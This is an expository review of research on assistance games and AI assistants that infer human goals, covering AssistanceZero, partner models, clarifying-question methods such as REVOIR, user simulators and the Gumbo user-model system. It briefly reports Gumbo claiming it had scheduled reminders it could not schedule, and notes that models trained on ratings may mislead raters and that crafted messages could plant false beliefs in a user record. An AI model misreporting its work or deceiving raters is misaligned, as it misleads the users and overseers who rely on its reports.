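The goal head does not need a list of designs. It produces ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions. The score is a sum over individual blocks, so these probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward for placing or breaking any one block.

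The search works in rounds, as it does in the chess model, but it needs the network's predictions for each step into the future:

1. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring those that have done well so far in the search or that the policy head suggests.
2. It draws an action for the person at random, using the probabilities from the human action head.
3. It works out the new situation and estimates the reward by averaging over the designs that the goal head considers possible.

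Each round ends with an estimate from the value head. After 100 rounds, the assistant mostly chooses the actions that the search tried most often.

Training alternates between playing games in this way and improving the network. The policy head learns to imitate the results of the search, and the value head learns to predict the rewards that followed. The other two heads receive a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability they gave to the true design or to the person's actual action. The design is hidden from the assistant during a game, but the training program has access to it and can use it to calculate the penalty.

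Laidlaw and colleagues tested the AssistanceZero assistant in 1,000 games with houses it had not seen in training. A simulated person, trained by behaviour cloning, worked alone and completed 70.8% of the house, placing or breaking 200 blocks. With the assistant, the pair completed 79.8%, and the simulated person placed or broke 158 blocks. The assistant built 27% of the house.

Turning off the search after training did not change these results, so the search seems to help by giving the network better examples to learn from. In a smaller test, an assistant without memory contributed nothing useful, probably because much of the evidence about the design comes from what the person did earlier and in what order.

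### Which partner model trains the best assistant

These tests paired the assistant with the same simulated person it had trained with. A real person might behave differently, so the researchers compared eight partner models. They recorded 18 games played by five people, and in half of the games an experienced Minecraft player acted as the assistant.

Two of the models learned to build houses through reinforcement learning, without the recordings. One used PPO with some added randomness, which approximates a Boltzmann model, and the other used AlphaZero. Three more were behaviour clones, trained on the games people played alone, the games they played with an assistant, or both.

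The last three used *piKL*, a method from a 2022 paper by Jacob and colleagues that combines imitation with search. A behaviour clone predicts which actions a person is likely to take, and a tree search checks which of these lead to a high reward. The search chooses actions by the same formula as in the chess model, where a number c sets how strongly to favour the likely actions. As c increases, the search goes from mostly pursuing reward to mostly copying the clone. In ten minutes, the modelled person built 82% of a house at c = 10 and 65% at c = 50, while real people built 80%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose c = 30, which gave 75% and predicted people's actions better than c = 10 did.

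The table compares four of the eight models. The behaviour clone and piKL model shown were trained on all the recordings. The prediction penalty is the average −log P of the actions people took when building alone, so lower is better.

| Partner model | Prediction penalty | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (roughly Boltzmann) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
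| Behaviour clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The models that only pursued reward built too quickly and predicted people badly. A penalty of 12.23 means that the PPO model typically gave the person's action about a 1 in 200,000 chance. Guessing evenly among the roughly 20,000 possible actions would have given a penalty of about 10. A Boltzmann model with β = 0 guesses evenly, so a model with a lower β would have predicted people better, though it would also have built more slowly.

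The behaviour clone was the best predictor, typically giving the person's actual action a probability of about 15%. But it built much less than people do. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that its small errors added up, as each one took it further from the situations in the recordings. The search in piKL lets the clone recover by repeatedly returning to actions that bring the house closer to the design.

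The researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight partner models and tested every assistant with every model. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two models that only pursued reward produced the worst. An assistant that trains with an unrealistically skilled builder gets little practice at helping someone who hesitates or makes mistakes, like the self-play agents in Overcooked. The most accurate predictor did not produce the best assistant. A partner model also has to behave realistically over a whole game, which accuracy averaged over single actions doesn't measure.

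The winning model doesn't describe anyone's limitations, such as forgetting parts of the blueprint or planning only a few blocks ahead. Any such habits are hidden in the clone's weights. The model's number c sets the balance between reward and imitation, and the researchers tuned it once for everybody. The model also plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it can't represent someone who leaves a job for the assistant to finish. A more interpretable version seems possible, since the chess model has a fitted search budget for each group of players. But none of the eight models had a parameter for memory or planning depth, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding one would produce a better assistant.

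### Building with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant trained with the piKL model from all the recordings, and compared it with two others that had no explicit model of a goal. The first was trained much as companies train code-completion programs. It learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a person's next action without seeing the design, and tended to act only when it was confident. The second started from the first assistant's network and learned to copy the experienced player who had acted as the assistant in the recorded games. This resembles *supervised fine-tuning*, a common stage in training chatbots, in which a language model learns to imitate good answers.

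The piKL model served as the simulated person in tests of all three assistants. Alone, it completed 90.0% of the house with 245 actions. It took 240 actions with the code-completion assistant and 241 with the fine-tuned one, each of which built less than 3% of the house. With the AssistanceZero assistant, it took 179 actions. That assistant built 26% of the house, and the pair completed 92.6%.

In a study, sixteen people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. The researchers didn't tell them which assistant they were working with. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < .05, one-sided test). On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the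 human expert. With so few people, the margins of error were between 0.3 and 0.5 points, but the fine-tuned assistant was clearly rated the least helpful.

The participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. The researchers did not program this response. The assistant had learned that walls usually have an even height, so one broken block was evidence that the whole row was too high.

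The comparison put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded games of expert help to copy, while commercial assistants learn from far more examples. The researchers did try 540 combinations of training settings to get the most out of those games. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the next stage in training many chatbots, in which people rate the model's answers. They thought people would find it too hard to judge single moves in this game, because most are just steps in one direction or another.

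Some researchers argue that assistance games could replace training on human ratings for language models. Human raters can be fooled, so a model that learns from their ratings may gain by misleading them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's hidden goal, not on whether the person is satisfied. For example, a coding assistant could train with a simulated user and earn its reward by passing tests that the user can't see. Fixing bugs that the user hasn't noticed could then increase its reward. This remains a proposal, and it depends on having a language model that behaves enough like a real user.

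The people in the Minecraft study also had a fixed blueprint and could see it throughout. Someone designing their own house might change their mind halfway through, but the assistant cannot represent this because the goal never changes in its game.

### What an assistant can be guaranteed to learn

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves such guarantees for a simpler game with many short rounds. In each round, the person has a preference, which can differ from the previous round's, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and chooses a reply. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which the assistant sees.

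The researchers measure success by *assistance regret*:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward actually earned)

They describe a learning algorithm for each player and prove that with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if the best pair of policies would earn 0.9 points per round, the players will eventually average at least about 0.57.

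The 63% figure comes from the structure of the problem. Suppose the person can press one of a few buttons, the assistant has a fixed reply to each, and the person presses the button whose reply suits them best. Adding a reply helps less when the existing replies already satisfy most preferences, and fast methods can guarantee 63% of the best result for problems with this property. Choosing a limited number of replies to satisfy as many preferences as possible is a well-known hard problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use it to prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63%, unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists believe to be different (RP and NP) are the same. This limit applies to guarantees that cover every game, and the players may do much better in a particular game.

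Learning can be slow. Total regret grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds. The person and the assistant can speed this up by agreeing beforehand on a code that lets the person use a series of actions to tell the assistant which policy to switch to. Total regret then grows roughly in proportion to √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

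This assistant needs no partner model. It keeps a separate record for each action the person can take and learns from the rewards which reply works best. It can do this only because it sees the reward after every round, unlike the Minecraft assistant. The proof also requires the person to follow an algorithm. In each round, the person uses all their past preferences to calculate a good pair of policies, then carries out their own half. The algorithm rarely changes what the person's actions mean, which gives the assistant time to learn them, but real people may be less consistent.

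The preferences also have to be fixed before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if preferences can change in response to what the players do, then in some games the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds under any learning algorithm. The guarantee also doesn't cover a long task like building a house, where the assistant has to work out a single goal from many actions, because each round consists of one action and one reply. The researchers leave that case to later work.

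## Understanding requests and deciding when to ask

So far, most assistants have had to work out what people want by watching what they do. People can also say what they want, but they usually leave a lot out. Someone who carries a tray towards a closed door and says "Could you get that?" expects the listener to know what "that" means. An assistant has to interpret the words and actions together and, if it is still unsure, choose between guessing and asking.

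### A request as evidence

Under Bayes' rule, a request is evidence about a person's goal, just as an action is. For each possible goal, the assistant estimates how likely the person would be to say those words if they had that goal.

Suppose someone in a kitchen says "Can you get me a cup?" as they walk towards the coffee machine. They want either coffee or water, and the assistant starts by giving each a probability of 50%. Someone who wants coffee would walk that way 80% of the time and say "cup" 60% of the time. Someone who wants water would walk that way 20% of the time and say "cup" 30% of the time, because they would usually ask for a glass. The probability of coffee is 67% based on the words alone and 80% based on the walk alone. To use both, the assistant multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 for coffee and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03 for water. The probability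 of coffee is then 0.24 / 0.27, or 89%.

This calculation assumes that once the goal is fixed, the person's words don't depend on where they walk. But people usually ask for help with the part of a plan that they aren't doing themselves. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, the 2024 paper with the two ways of helping someone collect a gem, builds this into a method called CLIPS. It models the person in four steps:

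1. The person has a goal and makes a joint plan, which covers what both they and the assistant will do.
2. They carry out their own part, with errors that follow the Boltzmann formula.
3. From time to time they speak, and mention a few of the important actions that come next in the plan.
4. They put those actions into words. A language model estimates how likely they would be to use the words that the assistant heard.

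The assistant then works backwards:

P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(plan | goal) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

The assistant has to leave its own actions out of this calculation. If it treated its standing still as part of the person's plan, it would conclude that the person had a goal they needed no help with.

In one test maze, the person asks for "the red key" when there are three. An assistant that takes the request literally could bring any of them. CLIPS brings the one that fits a sensible plan, given the person's own movements. In another maze, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, and CLIPS collects both. In a simulated home, someone puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out that the person wants three of each.

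The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems, each with four gems as possible goals. On average, it gave the true goal a probability of 74%. It averaged 55% using only the request and 31% using only the actions. The hundred people who judged the same problems averaged 67%. In 25 household problems, the figures were 63% for CLIPS, 37% for the request alone and 25% for the actions alone. In the maze problems, plans were 26% to 68% longer when the assistant used only one kind of evidence or took the request literally.

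GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, gave the true gem a probability of 29%, barely better than guessing. Later models are far more capable, so this result is now mostly of historical interest. The rest of the comparison is limited in a way that matters more today, because although the judges were real people, the researchers wrote the requests themselves and a program stood in for the person receiving help. That program planned in much the way CLIPS assumes, and CLIPS also had a complete list of possible goals.

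### Letting a language model predict the person

In CLIPS, a language model scores the words, and a conventional planner works out what the person would do under each goal. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this second step too.

In their experiment, a person and a robot arm build a structure together from nine coloured pieces. Each has a flat picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither can see the other's picture. The robot starts with four candidates for the person's picture and gives each a probability of 25%. For each candidate, a language model lists the moves the person might plausibly make if they had that picture. It then compares these lists with the moves the person actually made and rates how well each candidate fits. These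 ratings replace the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. Before the robot moves, an ordinary program checks that the piece is available, fits in the space and has something to rest on.

Five graduate students worked with three versions of the robot. They needed an average of 5.2 steps with the full system and 6.4 with a version that didn't infer their goal. With the third version, which followed a policy trained by self-play, only one person finished the task and the other four gave up in frustration. Those five attempts averaged 10.2 steps. Trust ratings averaged 68.6 before the experiment. They rose to 84.9 with the full system and 81.1 without goal inference, and fell to 57.1 with the self-play robot.

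With five people, a difference of 1.2 steps could easily be due to chance. The robot updated its estimate of the person's goal only about twice in each task, although the probability of the right picture rose on average with each update. The failure of the self-play robot is more convincing because it repeats what happened in Overcooked. In simulation, two self-play agents finished the structure every time, in five steps, but a self-play agent working with a language-model planner never finished it.

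Two language-model planners working together finished only 60% of the time and averaged 12 steps. Human participants paired with a language-model robot always finished, and in about half as many steps, so the humans probably did much of the coordinating.

Earlier methods were slow because they solved the whole task once for every goal, and using a language model in this way avoids that. The robot's estimate of the person's goal is also explicit, so a designer can check it at each step. However, the model that predicts the person's moves has no parameter for memory or planning depth, so the robot can only treat a lapse as evidence about the person's goal.

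### When a question is worth asking

CLIPS can't ask questions, and the researchers left that to later work. To decide whether to ask, an assistant needs to estimate the *value of information*, which is how much it expects the answer to improve later decisions.

Suppose an assistant is 70% sure what the person wants. The right action is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0, so acting immediately is worth 0.7 on average. Asking a question that reveals what the person wants is worth 1 − c, where c accounts for the person's time and annoyance. Asking is therefore better only if c is below 0.3.

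Many mistakes can be fixed, though. If the person can correct a wrong action at a cost of k, acting immediately is worth

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − k) = 1 − 0.3k

If the assistant is 70% sure what the user wants, asking now is worthwhile only if the burden of the question, c, is below 0.3k. When the assistant might open the wrong folder, k may be about 0.1, so c must be below 0.03. When it might permanently delete the wrong folder, k is at least 1, so even a question with a c of 0.2 is well worth asking. A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 80% sure" would treat both cases the same and be wrong in one of them.

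These figures assume that the answer is always right. Suppose there are only two possible goals, and the person's answer matches what they want 90% of the time. Following the answer is worth 0.9, so the question adds 0.2 instead of 0.3. If the answer is right only 70% of the time, the question adds nothing. The assistant keeps its guess if the answer agrees with it, and has no reason to switch if the answer disagrees, because the two goals are then equally likely. People may give unreliable answers when they are distracted or haven't decided yet.

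A question can also reduce uncertainty a lot and still be useless. Suppose an assistant is booking a train and doesn't know whether the person wants to leave on Friday or Saturday, or which of eight similar seats they would choose. Asking about the seat rules out seven possibilities, compared with only one for the day. But the wrong seat hardly matters, while a ticket for the wrong day ruins the trip. Many systems would still ask about the seat, because they choose the question with the highest *expected information gain*, which measures how much uncertainty an answer would remove.

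### Simulating the answer before asking

In the folder example, the possible goals and their probabilities were already known. In an ordinary conversation, the assistant has to come up with them itself. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a method called REVOIR that does this with a language model. They treat the conversation as an assistance game in which questions, answers and corrections are moves. At each turn, REVOIR goes through these steps:

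1. It writes several guesses about what the person wants, each in plain language, and gives each one a weight according to how well it fits the conversation.
2. It drafts a response and scores it against every guess. The weighted average is the expected reward for acting now.
3. It drafts several questions. For each question and each guess, it plays the part of a person who wants what the guess describes, and writes the answer that this person would give.
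4. It updates the weights after each simulated answer, drafts a new response and scores that too.

If the assistant's response will end the conversation, the two values to compare are

value of acting = expected reward now − cost of the response

value of asking = average, over the simulated answers, of the value of acting afterwards − cost of the question and answer

If the person can correct a wrong response, REVOIR also simulates the corrections. It adds the expected reward after a correction, minus a penalty for the correction, to the value of acting. REVOIR asks its best question only if asking has a higher value than acting.

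In one set of tests, the method estimated the probability of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the leading guess, so a weight of 70% gave a probability of 30%, as in the folder example. The penalty for a message depended on its length. For instance, there was no penalty for messages of up to 100 words from the assistant or 50 from the user. Beyond that, the penalty rose steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit.

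REVOIR looks only one question ahead. It may therefore miss a pair of questions that would be useful together but not separately.

### Breakfast with hidden preferences

In the first of two tests, assistants in a text-based simulation had to make breakfast for users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score was the percentage of preferences that the finished breakfast satisfied. All the assistants used the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B. The table gives the results for users whose preferences the assistants had not seen.

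| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask useful questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with other users' preferences as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the user's preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

When the examples included the user's own profile, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the preferences, compared with 44.1% for the fine-tuned assistant on users it had trained with. So REVOIR led by 13 to 15 percentage points and asked about a fifth as many questions, even though it had to ask them all before it started cooking and the other assistants could ask along the way.

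The decision rule explains only part of this success, because the way the assistant represented the user also made a large difference. The version in the table kept a separate probability for each preference, for example 72% that the user prefers butter to oil. Another version used the same rule but weighed complete profiles of preferences against each other. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of the preferences, about the same as an ordinary agent that reasons in words before each step. All three asked roughly two questions per task. The separate probabilities are also easier for a person to read and correct than a weighted set of profiles.

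### Questions with more than one answer

The second test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The answer depends on which version of the film the person means. Another language model simulated the user and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

With a small language model and the most generous word limits, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions and scored 0.553 when its answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, it asked 2.6 questions, received 1.3 corrections and scored 0.562, because it often calculated that it was better to answer and wait for a correction. Under the strictest word limits, allowing corrections slightly raised the total number of questions and corrections, from 1.9 to 2.2. A version of the method that tried to reduce uncertainty instead of improving the answer asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536 under the generous limits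 when its answer was final.

An ordinary agent using the same small model drafted 20 responses and voted on whether to ask. It scored 0.564 when its answer was final, slightly higher than REVOIR, but generated and read more than three times as much text.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also varied how much reasoning ordinary agents did before each step. The agents generally asked less as reasoning effort increased. Those using GPT-5.4-mini asked very little above the low setting, and their answers did not improve consistently. The researchers suggest that the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer rather than checking whether the model had understood the question.

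An assistant can also answer every version of an ambiguous question instead of guessing or asking. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did this, for example by listing the actors from four productions of *Miracle on 34th Street*. With some reasoning, these answers scored higher than those of every method that could ask questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalize long answers. This approach suits facts that are quick to list, but not tasks like cooking breakfast, where an assistant can't sensibly carry out every version.

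### How well simulated users match people

All the users in these tests were language models. REVOIR's representation of the user came from a different model or different instructions than the simulated user did, so it wasn't simply predicting itself. It still did well when the simulated user gave non-answers such as "I don't remember exactly" to a fifth of its questions.

As a further check, people from the researchers' university read some of the recorded conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, including 64 of the 71 where it had accepted the answer but only 8 of the 18 where it had rejected it. The simulated user was therefore pickier than people reading someone else's conversation.

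Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 simulated users play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people in how it spoke, what it revealed, how it reacted to errors, how often the assistant succeeded with it and how it rated the assistant. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. GPT-4o-mini, which played the user in REVOIR's question-answering test, scored 72.1.

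About 29% of real customers' messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Real customers were also less polite and tended to give information a piece at a time. The customer service assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but up to 77.8% with simulated users.

This difference could affect research on asking in two ways. When a simulated user gives complete, patient answers, questions seem more useful and less annoying than they would be with a distracted person. But if simulated users also explain more in their first message, there is less to ask about. So the results with simulated users don't show whether REVOIR would ask people too many questions or too few.

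A simulator that makes every assistant look too good can still pick out the better one, and the evidence for using simulators to compare assistants is more encouraging. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations between people and language models on maths tutoring or document writing. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style rated the assistants in much the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 in both tasks.

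Training an assistant with a simulated user is riskier, because the assistant can adapt to the simulator's quirks. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and asked 283 people to compare the results. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user. The assistant trained with it got higher scores from separate language-model judges for its conversations with that simulator, but people preferred this assistant to the untrained version only 51% of the time. Another simulator had learned from real people's messages to chatbots. People preferred the assistant trained with this simulator to the untrained version 58% of the time, and to the first assistant 57% of the time.

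On an automated test, a larger model produced a better assistant when it had learned from real messages, but not when it was role-playing. Better data about people seem to matter more here than a more capable simulator.

But training a simulator on real messages doesn't guarantee that it will be realistic in every setting. Suh and colleagues followed the approach of an earlier simulator, UserLM, which scored only 62.0 in Zhou and colleagues' customer service tasks. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent instead of the customer. A simulator trained on open-ended chats may be good practice for such chats but poor at playing a customer with detailed instructions. Similarly, in the Minecraft study, training with the partner model that best predicted people's individual actions did not produce the best assistant.

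### A user model written in sentences

REVOIR's guesses cover one request, but an assistant that works with the same person for months could keep a longer record. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds such a record from whatever appears on the person's screen.

The system turns screenshots into sentences about the user, each with a confidence score, a short explanation and a link to the observations behind it. If a wedding invitation appears, the system might record with full confidence that the user is going to a friend's wedding, and with a confidence of 0.4 that they need to buy or rent a suit. When new evidence arrives, the system looks up related sentences and revises them. The user can read, edit, delete and add sentences.

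The researchers built an assistant, Gumbo, on top of this record. Gumbo thinks of things it could do for the user, such as finding a suit to rent, and has to decide whether to interrupt them. Let P be the probability that the user would find a suggestion useful, B the benefit if they do, F the cost of an unwanted interruption and M the cost of staying silent when the suggestion would have helped. Gumbo interrupts if

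P × B − (1 − P) × F > −P × M

which is the same as P > F / (B + F + M). With B = 1, F = 1 and M = 0.5, it interrupts if P is above 40%. If the user is in a meeting and F rises to 4, P has to be above 73%. A language model estimates all four numbers from the record.

This rule still let too many suggestions through because it treats each one separately, even though a tenth interruption is more annoying than the first. The researchers therefore limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute.

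In the first study, the system read the last 200 emails of 18 people, who judged 76% of its sentences about them to be accurate. In the second, five people used Gumbo for five days, and 79% of the sentences were accurate. They rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and two of them wanted to keep using it. Another fifth of the suggestions were promising but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. In one case, it reported that it had scheduled reminders when it had no way to do so.

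The confidence scores were less impressive. Shaikh and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence in a sentence and the result (1 if the sentence was accurate, 0 if not), so lower is better. The system scored 0.17 with emails and 0.28 with screenshots. Giving every sentence a confidence equal to the overall accuracy would have scored about 0.18 and 0.17, so the raw confidence scores were about as good as a single fixed number with emails and worse with screenshots. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much and might be easy to correct. The scores did help identify the most reliable sentences, since every sentence with the highest confidence in the email study was accurate.

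Unlike a parameter such as a forgetting rate, which describes one thing about a person, a sentence can describe almost anything. But a forgetting rate gives a precise prediction of how often the person will turn back to check, which an assistant can test against their behaviour. A sentence such as "is struggling with the project" gives no definite prediction by itself, so REVOIR and Mangalindan and colleagues' robot use a language model to predict what someone who fitted the description would say or do. Their estimates therefore depend on how accurate those predictions are.

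Editing the record is useful because some errors come from messages other people send. In the email study, the system read a phishing message and attributed the interests in it to the user, with fairly high confidence. The user could delete the resulting sentence from the record, but only after noticing it. An attacker could also write messages intended to add false beliefs about the user to the record.

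People don't always want to read what an assistant has inferred about them, even when it is right. One participant found it validating to see that the system had detected their stress about unread emails. Another felt judged by a sentence about their trouble fixing bugs, and a third would have preferred to see only the suggestions. The system had a filter to keep private information out of its record, but participants in the email study still objected to 7 of 180 sentences on privacy grounds. All five people in the second study knew the researchers or knew someone who did, and one said they would never have installed the system otherwise.

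## Partners who adapt to the assistant

People who work with an assistant learn its habits, form beliefs about its goals and change their own behavior. Even in the 2019 Overcooked study, people seemed to learn to work around rigid agents. But most of the partner models so far describe a person whose habits stay the same whatever the assistant does.

A model that was accurate at first can therefore become inaccurate. For example, a gap left by the methodical builder meant a window with probability 90%. Suppose the builder notices that the assistant fills in walls quickly, and starts leaving a gap for it half of the times they want a solid wall. The correct probability falls to 46%, the same as for the haphazard builder. The assistant still calculates 90%, so it doesn't fill the gaps that the builder left for it.

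People do much of the adapting in a team. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) compared people with AI models in a coordination game, and only the people became consistently more successful with all five types of partner as the game went on. Research has paid less attention to adaptation by both the person and the AI. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, counts seven works on it and finds that almost nobody measures whether it improves teamwork over time.

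### Actions that show a goal

A person who knows an assistant is watching may choose actions partly to show it what they want. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) modelled this behaviour in an assistance game, where only the person knows the shared goal at the start. They call a person who acts this way *pedagogic* and a robot that expects this *pragmatic*.

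In their example, someone wants soup, but the robot thinks they want salad. Only salad needs spinach, and the person spends a turn waiting instead of preparing any. A robot that interprets actions literally, as if the person assumed it already knew which dish they wanted, doesn't work out that they want soup. A pragmatic robot seeing the same action reasons that someone who wanted salad would have prepared spinach to make that clear, so it concludes that the person wants soup.

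The modelled person follows a Boltzmann formula with one addition:

P(action | state, robot's belief, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(state, robot's belief, action; goal))

Because Q now depends on the robot's belief, an action can be valuable because it corrects that belief. Its value then depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which actions the person finds valuable. Fisac and colleagues solve for the action values and the robot's interpretation together, working backwards from the end of the task.

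With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic robot and its simulated partner cooked the right one 97% of the time. The rate was 46% when the person ignored the robot's inferences and the robot took the person's actions at face value. At β = 1, where the person is much more erratic, the rates were 29% and 24%.

The simulated person behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot expected, which a real person might not. A real person and the robot may also settle on different conventions. If the person can press a blue or a red button, blue could mean "bring the blue object", but the opposite code would work just as well if both used it. Fisac and colleagues expect people to favour the more obvious code, but their method does not model this choice.

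### Expecting a lesson from someone who isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. In their example, the robot knows it may use the pavement and watches someone to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is simply walking somewhere uses each surface half the time, while a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

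Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed, then sees the person use the pavement. If it assumes the person isn't teaching, the probability falls to 33%. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero, and that certainty is unjustified when the person wasn't teaching. A robot that fails to recognize teaching is only less sure than it could be.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game where the two share a score. From best to worst, or equal, the combinations are:

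1. The person teaches and the robot expects it.
2. The person teaches and the robot takes actions at face value.
3. The person simply acts and the robot takes actions at face value.
4. The person simply acts and the robot expects teaching.

The proof has one step for each neighbouring pair. First, expecting teaching is by definition the robot's best response to a teacher. Second, when the robot takes actions at face value, teaching must do at least as well as simply acting, or the person would have no reason to teach. Third, taking actions at face value is the robot's best response to someone who simply acts.

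They then used recordings of 60 people moving across coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. As the proof predicts, a robot that expected teaching from people who were simply acting did worse than one that took teachers' actions at face value. But even when people were told to teach, the robot that expected teaching identified the colours that lost points slightly less often than the one that didn't, though the difference was not significant. One reason is that the model of someone simply acting was a better fit for 30% of these people. In simulation, this mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching by about ten percentage points, too little to explain the whole result.

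A more accurate model of the mixture predicted people's moves better but did not improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan prove that better prediction can even make inference worse. Suppose an assistant assumes that coffee and tea are equally likely goals. In its records, one of the three people who wanted coffee went to the cupboard, as did two of the six who wanted tea. A model that predicts a third of each group will go to the cupboard fits the records perfectly, but with it the assistant assigns tea a 50% probability when someone goes there. A less accurate model that predicts two-thirds of the tea drinkers will go there raises this to 67%, which happens to be right, since two of the three people at the cupboard wanted tea. Its error offsets the assistant's false assumption, since tea was twice as popular as coffee.

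### What one round of reasoning can settle

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, from July 2026, describes a case where a person can't correct a robot that takes their actions at face value. The person and the robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, with the person going first. A low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

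Someone who wants the low shape puts their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape and thinks only about the blocks puts it there half the time. If the robot initially gives the low shape a probability of b, a block at the side raises this to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

The paper calls this an *inference ceiling*, because assuming that the person is more rational can't raise it. With b = 20%, the ceiling is 33%, so the robot still expects the tall shape and puts its own block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. The robot completes the tall shape either way, and the same happens whenever b is below one third.

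A robot that expects the person to teach it reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would put their block on top to remove any doubt. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the low shape, so the person can get either one. The paper proves that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if each goal has signals that no other goal shares and signalling does not reduce the reward. In these games, the computation is about as quick as planning with a known goal.

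The proof assumes perfectly rational players, and its result depends heavily on this assumption. The modelled person reasons about a robot that sometimes makes mistakes, and gains only a little by signalling. Under the paper's formulas, with b = 20% and the robot's β at 1, the probability of the low shape after a block at the side is 31% if the person's β is 1 and 71% if it is 5. With b = 1%, the person's β would have to be about 270 for the probability to pass 50%. The paper tested its method only in simulation, without human participants.

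It also replies to Milli and Dragan that expecting teaching gives people more control, even when the robot's model of them is wrong. In the blocks example, this control can come with more mistakes. With b = 20%, a robot that takes actions at face value always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. A robot that expects teaching is always right with a teacher. With people who simply act, it builds the right shape for everyone who wants the low one but only half of those who want the tall one, so it is right 60% of the time. People might learn to put their block on top after a few mistakes, but the one-round model doesn't include such learning.

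### Making the assistant easier to read

People also have to infer what the assistant is doing, and they aren't very good at it. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, showed 200 people an agent's moves on a grid and asked which of two goals it was heading for. They were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then trained agents to make their goals easier to recognize. They modelled an observer who infers an agent's goal by Bayes' rule, and gave the agent extra reward when its moves led this observer to infer the right goal. In a test with 300 people, participants identified the goals of these agents significantly more often. The training worked best when the modelled observer expected the agent to move as real people do, with detours, rather than take the shortest path.

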